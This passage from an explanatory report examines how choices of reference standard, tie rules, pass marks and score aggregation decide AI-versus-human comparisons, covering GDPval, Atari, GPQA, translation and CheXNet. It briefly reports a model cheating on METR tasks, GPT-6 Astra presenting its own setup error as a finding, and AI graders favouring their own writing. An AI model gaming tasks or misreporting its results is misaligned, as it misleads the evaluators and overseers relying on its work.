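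Reddy and Karmakar first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the search results contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and the correct answer, word for word. A model could have seen these questions, but the search does not show that it did. They also estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying the accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

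For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions so that they referred to key people or things indirectly. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. They may have memorised the original wording, or the new questions may have been harder, but Reddy and Karmakar did not test whether people's scores fell too. GPT-4o was the only model that did no worse on the indirect questions, perhaps because it had written them. The largest drops, 19.8 points in law and in ethics, were each measured on about 17 questions.

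In the third experiment, the models had to fill in either a missing word in the question or a missing wrong answer option. Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of questions on average, and they take this as evidence that the models had memorised most of the test. That figure probably overstates memorisation, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A wrong option is much harder to guess word for word, and the models reproduced one for 14.2% of questions on average.

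A contamination rate of around 14% can reverse a close result. A system that answers every leaked question correctly and 80% of the others would score 82.8%, beating an expert who scores 82%, even though the expert does better on new questions. The same rate could not produce a lead as large as MAI-DxO's 47 points over physicians with references.

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing new questions after a model's training data ends and keeping them private. Reddy and Karmakar recommend at least 100 to 200 questions in each field. They also suggest trying the questions on people first, because if the new questions are harder than the old ones, a model could score lower on them even if it hadn't memorised the old ones.

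## What counts as a right answer or a win?

After an analyst chooses the people and sets their working conditions, someone still has to mark the answers. Changing the reference standard (the source of the correct answers) or the outcome encoding (the scoring rule) can change the winner.

### Where the right answers come from

| Reference standard | How it settles the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
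| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue from the patient | Doctors usually take tissue only from patients who already look suspicious, so a cancer that everyone missed stays hidden |
| Follow-up | Researchers wait to see whether the disease appears | It takes years, patients drop out, and a cancer that began after the scan can look like a missed one |
| Expert panel | Several specialists agree on a label | The whole panel can make the same mistake |
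| Official answer key | The author of the question supplies the answer | The key may be wrong, or a system may have seen it in training |
| Preference | Judges compare two pieces of work and choose the better one | Judges may reward style, or work that resembles their own |

A panel's labels favour the side whose judgements are more like the panel's. Suppose 100 patients have both a scan and a biopsy, and the biopsies show that 30 have cancer. A panel of radiologists sees only the scans, misses five faint tumours and labels 25 patients as having cancer. A doctor with the same training misses those five tumours and one more. An AI system finds four of the five faint tumours but misses the fifth, along with one that the panel saw. Neither the doctor nor the AI system flags a healthy patient. Scored against the biopsies, the AI system finds 28 of the 30 cancers and the doctor finds 24. Scored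 against the panel's labels, each finds 24 of 25, and the four faint tumours that the AI system found count as false alarms.

| | Correct calls, judged by biopsy | Correct calls, judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 98 | 95 |
| Doctor | 94 | 99 |

The AI system wins by four when biopsies determine the right answers and loses by four when the panel does, because the panel's labels count its four best findings as false alarms. The bias can also favour the AI. A system trained on labels from specialists similar to those on the panel will have learned their habits, so it can outscore a doctor who disagrees with them for good reasons. This problem affects some well-known claims in radiology.

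Using biopsies to determine the right answer can also introduce bias. If a hospital's radiologists decide who gets a biopsy, the cancers they overlook are never counted, and their sensitivity looks better than it is. Long follow-up, as in PI-CAI, reduces this problem.

People also make mistakes that they recognise as soon as they see the answer key, and an analyst has to decide whether to count these as errors. One example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test with 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Experts who had a PhD in the subject or were studying for one got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they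 recognised in hindsight.

David Rein and colleagues, who created GPQA, raised the experts' score from 65% to 74% by discounting clear mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. *Sanity Checks* instead describes the discount as removing questions that the experts judged to be flawed. Removing a flawed question can help a model as much as a person, but forgiving mistakes helps only the people, because nobody asks the model whether it knew the answer. A model that scored 70% would have beaten the experts' lower score but not their higher one. The lower score is a fair record of how the experts performed on the test, and the higher one is closer to what they knew.

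AI models now score above both baselines. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither 65% nor 74% is an exact baseline for the subset, though, because Diamond contains questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts'.

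### The dispute over machine translation

For some work, such as translation, no answer key can list every good answer, so researchers rely on people's judgments. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the system and for human translators. Under that definition, small or noisy tests make parity easier to claim because they often fail to detect a real difference. A claim of equality therefore needs a margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal.

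Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the claim on the same translation task. They asked professional translators to compare a human and a machine translation of the same text and choose the better one or call a tie. Some comparisons covered single sentences and others whole documents. The translators judged how well the English conveyed the Chinese (adequacy) and how well it read as English (fluency).

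| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On adequacy, the machine version was slightly ahead for single sentences, by a margin that chance could explain, and the human version was clearly ahead for whole documents. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version even for single sentences, so Microsoft's claim depended on who the judges were as well as on how much text they saw. Judges who see only one sentence at a time can't catch some mistakes, such as calling the same body "the committee" in one sentence and "the commission" in the next.

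Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English. When they used only text originally written in Chinese, the evidence was against parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations. Toral then re-examined claims of parity or better in three language directions from a 2019 translation competition, and rejected all except a claim of parity from English to German.

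*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) went further by having professional translators mark individual errors with the whole document in view. The translators clearly preferred human translations to those of the best systems in the 2020 competition, and they ranked the systems very differently than the competition's crowd workers had. All of these systems are older than today's language models, so the tests refute the early claims but don't show how current systems compare with professional translators.

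### What a tie is worth

Läubli and colleagues allowed ties, and any analyst who does so has to decide how to count them. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of work samples, with one sample in each pair by an AI system and the other by an expert. The AI wins 38, ties 14 and loses 48. The last column of the table shows what each rule for counting ties would give if the two sides had 43 wins each and the same 14 ties.

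| Rule | Calculation | AI's score | Score if both sides were level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | (38 + 14) / 100 | 52% | 57% |
| A tie counts as half a win | (38 + 7) / 100 | 45% | 50% |
| Drop the ties | 38 / 86 | 44% | 50% |
| Wins only | 38 / 100 | 38% | 43% |

When ties count as wins, two evenly matched sides each score 50% plus half the share of ties, which is 57% here. The AI system matched or beat the expert in 52% of comparisons, and the expert matched or beat the AI in 62%, so the AI was behind. A headline could truthfully report only the 52%, and most readers would take it to mean that the AI was slightly ahead.

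Readers can often work out who is ahead even when a report gives only *s*, the combined share of wins and ties. The AI wins more often than it loses only if the share of ties is below 2*s* − 1. In the example, *s* is 52%, so the limit is 4%. Ties make up 14%, so the AI is behind.

The AI won 38 of the 100 comparisons and lost 48, so its wins minus its losses come to −0.10 per comparison, with a standard error of √(38 + 48 − 10²/100) / 100 = 0.092. The 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.08, so 100 comparisons are too few to show which side does better work.

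"Wins or ties" is a reasonable measure for a manager who wants to know how often a cheaper system would do at least as well as an employee. It is a poor basis for claiming that the system is better than the employee, because that claim requires more wins than losses.

### GDPval

The best-known figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, count ties as wins. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that people do mostly on computers and that account for the most pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task comes with reference files and asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The average task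 takes an expert about seven hours.

The published comparisons cover a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

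Removing the labels did not fully hide who had done the work. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The tasks were unusually well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out what the task required.

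In the original results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The human experts therefore won 52.4% outright, so the model was behind however ties are counted. Patwardhan and colleagues nonetheless wrote that models matched or outperformed experts "in just over half the tasks", which the 47.6% figure does not support.

Newer models score much higher. OpenAI published the 2026 figures in the table below when it announced GPT-5.5. The last column applies the 2*s* − 1 rule.

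| Model | Wins or ties | Expert wins | The model is ahead if ties are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% | 52.4% | Never ahead |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 69.8% |

OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 doesn't report wins separately from ties. But for GPT-5.5 to be only level with the experts, graders would have had to call a tie in about 70% of comparisons, which is very unlikely when they are ranking two separately produced pieces of seven hours' work. The rule for ties mattered most when models were close to parity. It still affects how far ahead the strongest models are on these tasks, but no longer whether they are ahead.

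Even the original paper is unclear about how often the AI won, not counting ties. Its cost analysis lists a "win rate" of 39.0% for GPT-5 and defines a win as a deliverable that the grader rated better than the human's. But OpenAI later reported a combined win and tie rate of 38.8% for GPT-5, so the 39.0% probably includes ties despite the definition.

More recent announcements are harder to compare with human work. OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's results on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that 254-point gap means the stronger model should score about 81% against the weaker one, counting a tie as half. OpenAI's table rates eight AI models and no human professionals, so it can't show whether any model beats an expert. EconoTimes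 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had announced its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, without a GDPval score.

OpenAI still uses GDPval in its economic research. In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar report that businesses' use of the most capable models grew faster where GDPval scores had improved more.

### People or models as graders

GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Some of this disagreement is random, and random grading errors move a system's win rate towards 50%. If a system's work is better in 60% of pairs, and graders pick the worse one 20% of the time, its measured win rate will be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. More comparisons will make that estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 60%.

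Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models as graders. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. They still recommend human graders and do not consider the model a full substitute.

Two graders that agree with experts about equally often can still reach different verdicts. For example, each might disagree with the experts on a third of pairs, one at random and the other always in favour of polished formatting. Random errors would make the gap between contestants less clear, but a consistent bias towards formatting could change the winner. Self-preference is a particular risk when the grader is related to a contestant. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models used as graders recognise and favour their own writing.

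The design of an AI grader gives analysts more choices. RAND, an American research organisation, tested five ways to build one, including a single set of marking instructions, a checklist and a separate score for each criterion. An analyst could choose among them after seeing whether each one favours the AI or the human experts.

### Average score or pass mark

Graders who mark work against a list of requirements can give partial credit or demand that the work reach a pass mark, and the choice can change who wins. Suppose an AI system and an expert each do ten tasks with ten requirements each. The AI meets eight requirements on every task. The expert meets all ten on seven tasks but only two on each of the other three. With partial credit, the AI wins by 80% to 76%. If work must meet all ten requirements to pass, the expert wins by seven tasks to none.

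| Measure | AI system | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requirements met | 80% | 76% |
| Tasks passed, if all ten requirements are necessary | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tasks passed, if eight are enough | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The AI wins on average, loses badly with a strict pass mark and wins easily with a looser one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into this difference when it tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version of the test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders held the work to the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But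 they write that "a 65% score is still a failed task", and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

An average score can hide a serious mistake. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. It might still earn points on a checklist for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report, although its main conclusion was wrong. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the models being scored earned many of their points on the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean that the work is two thirds of the way to automation.

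The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. The two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

Results also depend on which tasks are tested. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes a pass rate of zero on the rest less surprising. Epoch disclosed the removal, and dropping the task makes sense for a test meant to find what models can't yet do. However, a fair estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would have to include that task.

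An average score suits work that a person will edit anyway, because a draft that meets 80% of the requirements may save more time than one that meets 60%. It is also better for tracking progress, since it can rise for months before any task passes. A pass mark is the right measure when people will use the work without correcting it, or when one mistake can ruin the result, as in a drug dose or a structural calculation.

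Checking a model's work takes time too. In GDPval's cost analysis, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review an attempt by a model. GPT-5 needs about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as the expert. But suppose the expert reviews one attempt by GPT-5, accepts it in 39% of cases and otherwise does the task alone. The task then takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes on average, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would make the expert slower.

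These estimates count an attempt as usable only if the grader preferred it to the human's, which is a stricter standard than most employers would apply. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts called the model's work bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they judged it better than the human's. In the remaining 48% or so, they called it acceptable but weaker. If all work rated acceptable or better counts as a pass, GPT-5's pass rate rises from 39% to roughly 82%, and the expert using it becomes about 2.2 times as fast.

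Analysts who set a pass mark also need a rule for attempts that reach the required result by cheating. METR (2026) faced this problem when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model can complete half of the time.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
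| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

When a model cheats, counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not do the task honestly, which may be untrue. Counting it as a success gives credit for work that nobody would accept. Dropping such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

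## How are many scores combined into one verdict?

A test with many tasks produces many scores, but a headline usually gives one result. The aggregation rule turns the scores into that result. Two analysts can agree on every score and still disagree about who won because they use different aggregation rules. Pooling several people's answers is a separate step that happens before marking.

The best-documented example is the Atari 2600, an early home console. Researchers have long tested AI programs on several dozen of its games, which the programs learn by trial and error, using the screen and the score. Since 2015 their developers have claimed human-level and then superhuman play, and those claims have depended heavily on how the scores were combined across games and which human scores they were compared with.

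### The human-normalised score

Points from different games can't simply be averaged, because 30 points is a good score in Breakout and a terrible one in Seaquest. In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, put every game on a common scale, where random button-pressing scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

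*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses and lists the 2015 reference scores. In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the human tester averaged 30.5. A program that clears the first screen of bricks has 448 points, so its normalized score is (448 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 15.5, or 1,550%.

The same percentage can mean very different things in different games. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report Skiing scores of −17,098 for random play, −4,337 for the human tester and −3,272 for a perfect run, so a perfect run scores only 108%. In Beam Rider, which has no such ceiling, the program MuZero scored 27,469%. An average of these percentages depends mostly on the games where very high scores are possible.

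### Six rules and five games

Suppose an AI system plays five games and scores 900%, 150%, 90%, 60% and 40% of human level. The table shows the results of six aggregation rules, and how each result would change if the best score rose to 9,000% or the worst fell to zero.

| Rule | Result | Best game at 9,000% | Worst game at 0% | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 248% | 1,868% | 240% | Enormous scores, even in one game |
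| Geometric mean | 124% | 196% | 0% | Proportional gains in any game, with no complete failures |
| Interquartile mean (here, without the best and worst games) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Good results in the middle of the range |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 90% | A good score in the middle game |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 78% | 78% | 70% | Reaching human level in every game |
| Games won | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Being ahead, by any amount, in many games |

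The AI is ahead under the first two rules, level under the third, and behind on the median and on games won. The capped mean can never exceed 100%, so it measures how far the AI falls short of human level and cannot show that the AI is better overall.

One extreme score can distort the mean, and this weakness was clear from the start. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari test, noted that one learning method looked much better than its rivals on average only because of its score in a single game, Zaxxon.

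The mean also depends on which side's score counts as 100%. If the AI's score in each game counts as 100%, the human scores are 11%, 67%, 111%, 167% and 250%, which average 121%. The AI therefore averages 248% of the human's level, while the human averages 121% of the AI's, so either side can be described as ahead. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It is the fifth root of the product of the five scores (9 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.916), which is 1.24. Measuring the human against the AI instead gives 1/1.24, or 81%, so both calculations put the AI ahead. However, one score of zero makes the whole result zero, and the geometric mean does not work for a program that plays worse than random.

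A single very high score can't distort the median, but the median reflects little beyond the middle score. In the example, the AI could score zero in its two worst games and its median would still be 90%. The median is also easy to raise. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that developers can do so by tuning their program for games near the middle. Improving the third game from 90% to 101% would lift the median above human level and give the AI three wins out of five.

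All six rules treat the games as equally important, which is also a choice. If the five games had weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, starting with the AI's best game, the mean would be 369%. With the weights reversed, it would be 127%.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its scoring uses weights, a cap and a penalty for inefficiency. According to *VISTA* (2026), the score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is roughly the median number among first-time human players who finished the level. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%. One that needs five would score 400%, but scores are capped at 115%. Later levels count for more, so the first three levels of a six-level game carry only 6/21, or 29%, of the weight. Leaving out players who never finished a level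 probably makes the human baseline harder to beat.

*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes a way to estimate the median score across 57 Atari games from weighted scores on only three of them, with more than half of the weight on a game called Name This Game.

### A tester with two hours of practice

The human baseline in the human-normalised score came from one professional tester, so it cannot show how much skilled players differ. Mnih and colleagues gave the tester about two hours of practice on each game, then averaged the scores from roughly 20 attempts of up to five minutes each. The tester played without sound and could not pause, save or reload. The program, DQN, trained on about 38 days' worth of play per game.

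Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of the tester's score as human level, and DQN passed that threshold in 29 of 49 games. They described its performance as "comparable to that of a professional human games tester". A threshold of 100% would have been just as natural and harder to pass.

Beginners can quickly match the tester, who had only two hours of practice. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online to each play one of four games they had never tried. In three of the games, players reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat favors the beginners, because the researchers plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average. The result still suggests that the tester was far from the limit of human ability.

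### World records

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester with the human world record for each of 58 games. On the old scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median world record was about 4,400% and the mean 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading program at the time, had a median of about 200% on the old scale, but the same published scores had a median of 4.2% when measured against the records. Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

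Toromanoff and colleagues then retrained Rainbow under stricter rules. For example, the console sometimes repeated the program's previous action, so the program could not succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. They also varied how long each game could last.

| Time limit per game | Rainbow's median (world record = 100%) | Mean | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
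| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

The time limit matters because in some easy games a good program never dies, so its score grows with time. People set many of the records over several hours.

World records are a much higher baseline than the tester's scores. A record is the best single performance by anyone, including people who devoted years to one game, while a program's score is an average over many attempts. The records are the right comparison for a claim that a program plays better than any person, but a program can fall far short of them and still beat almost everyone. The 200% and the 4.2% come from the same scores, and "superhuman" fits only the first, and only if the word means better than one moderately practised player.

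### How later agents fared

Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, was the first program to beat the tester in all 57 games, but on some measures it was worse than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program. Badia and colleagues report results for both programs.

| Measure | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
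| Games in which it beat the tester | 51 | 57 |
| 5th percentile (near the bottom of its scores) | 0.03% | 117% |

MuZero scored very highly in most games but learned almost nothing in a few, such as Venture, where it did no better than random play. Badia and colleagues argue that the capped mean is a better measure of general ability because it emphasises the games where a program is below human level. That is a good reason, though the capped mean also favours their own program. MuZero would be better for anyone who wanted the highest typical score.

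Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to beat the tester in the last game, Skiing. At the console's 60 frames per second, that is about 41 years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a program, MEME, that beat the tester in all 57 games with 390 million frames, or about 75 days. MEME's median score was lower than Agent57's, 1,185% against 1,933%, though both had a capped mean of 100%.

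Once the best programs scored above 100% on every game, the capped mean could no longer separate them, and some researchers switched to comparing scores with human world records. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) had already recommended measuring each game's score against the world record and capping it there. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan, Zhuang and colleagues reported a mean of 10,078% of the tester's level, but their program beat the world record in only 24 of the 57 games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives that program an average of about 77% on the record scale and reports that no program had yet reached 80%.

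Even a complete set of wins covers only the games as they were tested. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made small changes to 17 Atari games. Most of the changes should make the games easier or leave them about as hard. In Pong, the opponent stood still after returning the ball, and programs that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball played badly. Every type of program did worse on the changed games, although one, IMPALA, still averaged above the human reference score. People coped far better. The programs' wins on the original games still stand, but an average over the changed versions would have given a much less favorable verdict.

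### Medians from a few runs

The same learning program can get quite different scores if its developers train it twice, because training involves chance. Training takes a lot of computation, so most researchers do it only a few times per game. Badia and colleagues averaged six runs for Agent57 and three for the other programs they trained.

With only a few runs per game, the median score across games is noisy and can also be biased. Suppose a program always scores 40% in one game and 100% in another. In a third game, it is equally likely to score 0% or 240%, so its true average there is 120%. The median of the three true averages is 100%. With one run per game, the median is equally likely to be 40% or 100%, so it averages 70%. With two runs per game, it averages 85%. More runs bring the expected median closer to the true median, while the expected mean is correct with any number of runs.

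In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five programs 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours' worth of play for training. They then drew smaller sets of runs at random to see how much the median changed. They estimated that closer to 50 to 100 runs were needed, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. Most published results on this test came from three or five runs. When they compared one program with an otherwise identical copy whose scores were 10% higher, they needed 100 runs to detect the improvement reliably from medians.

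Some published rankings were probably wrong. A program called CURL had appeared better than an older one called DER, partly because CURL's developers had reported its highest score during training instead of its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated both in the same way, DER was better. An unreliable median is just as much of a problem when a program is compared with a person, whose score is set at 100%.

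Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the scores from all runs of all games, drops the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, it averages about the middle 65 of 130 scores, so one outlier cannot dominate it as it can a mean. It also needs fewer runs to give a stable answer than a median, which depends on the size of only one or two scores.

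However, a program can fail completely in nearly a quarter of its runs without affecting its interquartile mean, and MuZero's six losses to the tester would probably not affect it either. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting the "optimality gap", the average shortfall from human level, which would be 22% in the five-game example. They found that the ranking of programs could change with the measure, and they suggest publishing a curve that shows what share of runs exceeds each possible score. The curve can show differences that a single average hides. For example, IQN did better than Rainbow at reaching 200% of human level or more, but worse at reaching lower levels.

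### Groups of unequal size

Combining cases from different groups can reverse a comparison even when no score is extreme. In this invented example, an AI system and a team of doctors each read 1,000 scans, but the hospital sends most of the hard ones to the doctors.

| | AI system | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scans read correctly | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard scans read correctly | 120 of 200 (60%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
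| All scans read correctly | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

The doctors are better at both easy and hard scans, yet the AI is nine points ahead overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The overall scores depend on how hard each side's scans were as well as how well each side read them. If each side had read 500 easy scans and 500 hard ones, the AI would have been right on 75% and the doctors on 82.5%.

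The reversal cannot happen if both sides answer the same cases, as in PI-CAI's reader study, because both then face the same mix of easy and hard cases. It can happen when hospitals route cases by difficulty or experts choose their own tasks. It could also have happened in the 2025 test of MAI-DxO, because the AI's headline score included many cases that the physicians did not attempt.

Separating the groups is not always right. Suppose more of the AI system's scans are easy because it also helps technicians take clearer pictures. Comparing the two sides only within the easy and hard groups would then hide that benefit, and the total would be the fairer measure. An analyst has to know why the groups differ in size before deciding whether to combine them.

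### Win rate and average margin

A win rate counts how often one side does better, while an average margin also depends on the size of each win. In the five-game example, the AI loses three games but is ahead by 148 percentage points on average because one of its wins is very large.

A forecaster can also win most questions but have the worse average score. In the earlier Brier score example, where three of four events happen, the forecaster who always says 95% beats the one who always says 70% by 0.0875 on each of those three, but loses by 0.4125 on the fourth. Win rate and mean score also disagree in a forecasting tournament run by Metaculus, a prediction platform.

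A forecaster judged only by win rate can gain by exaggerating. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance and expects her rival to say 70%, she can say 71% and win whenever the event happens, which should be about 70% of the time. The extra point makes her forecasts slightly less accurate but does not lower her win rate.

Average margins suit outcomes that add up, such as money, working hours or patients harmed, because one large loss can cancel many small gains. Win rates are more useful when units differ between tasks and can't be converted, as with points in Pong and Skiing. But a win rate can make a trivial advantage look decisive. Agarwal and colleagues note that their version, the probability that one program outperforms another on a random task, can't distinguish a program that is 1% better on every task from one that is 100% better.

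## Did AI systems read scans better than radiologists?

Radiology produced some of the first widely publicised claims that AI outperforms doctors. The early tests used small sets of old images and compared the system with one radiologist at a time. In breast screening, larger studies that used the decisions radiologists had made at work reversed most of these results. Some newer systems have found more cancers in real screening than a single radiologist, but not more than two radiologists together.

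### CheXNet and pneumonia

In November 2017 researchers at Stanford University announced CheXNet, a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Software had labelled these images by searching the accompanying radiology reports for 14 conditions. For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience each labelled 420 images from the collection.

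The radiologists' own labels served as the reference standard. In an early version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three. The four results all fell below CheXNet's ROC curve, so CheXNet could have beaten each radiologist at a suitable cut-off. Stanford Medicine announced in *algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017) that CheXNet did better than "expert radiologists working alone".

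The final version used a different measure, the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against precision (the share of positive calls that are correct):

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435, higher than the four radiologists' average of 0.387 but lower than the best radiologist's 0.442. It had beaten all four in an earlier comparison using an ROC curve, which lets a system use a different cut-off against each radiologist, whereas an F1 score uses a single cut-off.

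The scores look low because the radiologists often disagreed. If two readers each diagnose pneumonia in 50 images and one has an F1 score of 0.387 against the other, they agree on only about 19 of those images. CheXNet's lead therefore shows that it agreed with the four radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another, but not that it was right more often about who had pneumonia.

F1 also depends on how common the disease is in the sample. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.80 if 50 of 100 patients have the disease, but 0.29 if 50 of 1,000 do. So CheXNet's F1 of 0.435 isn't comparable with an F1 score from a hospital's ordinary patients.

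HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?* summarises a panel discussion in which one of two objections concerned the labels in ChestX-ray14, which a panellist had found to be only about 50% accurate. The Stanford radiologists relabelled the test images, so these errors could have made CheXNet worse at reading scans but could not have directly inflated its score. However, Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* warns that labels from individual readers, like those from software, can contain errors, so new labels can also be wrong.

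The other objection was about the meaning of "pneumonia". Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, asked whether the labels referred to an appearance on the X-ray or to the illness itself. Doctors diagnose the illness from symptoms and other tests as well as the image, and a patient with a weak immune system can have pneumonia with a clear X-ray. CheXNet and the four radiologists saw only the image, so the test could show at most that CheXNet recognises what radiologists think pneumonia looks like.

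Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody in the test had the patient's history or earlier scans. They also supplied only front views, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. They concluded that the test probably underestimated radiologists' performance.

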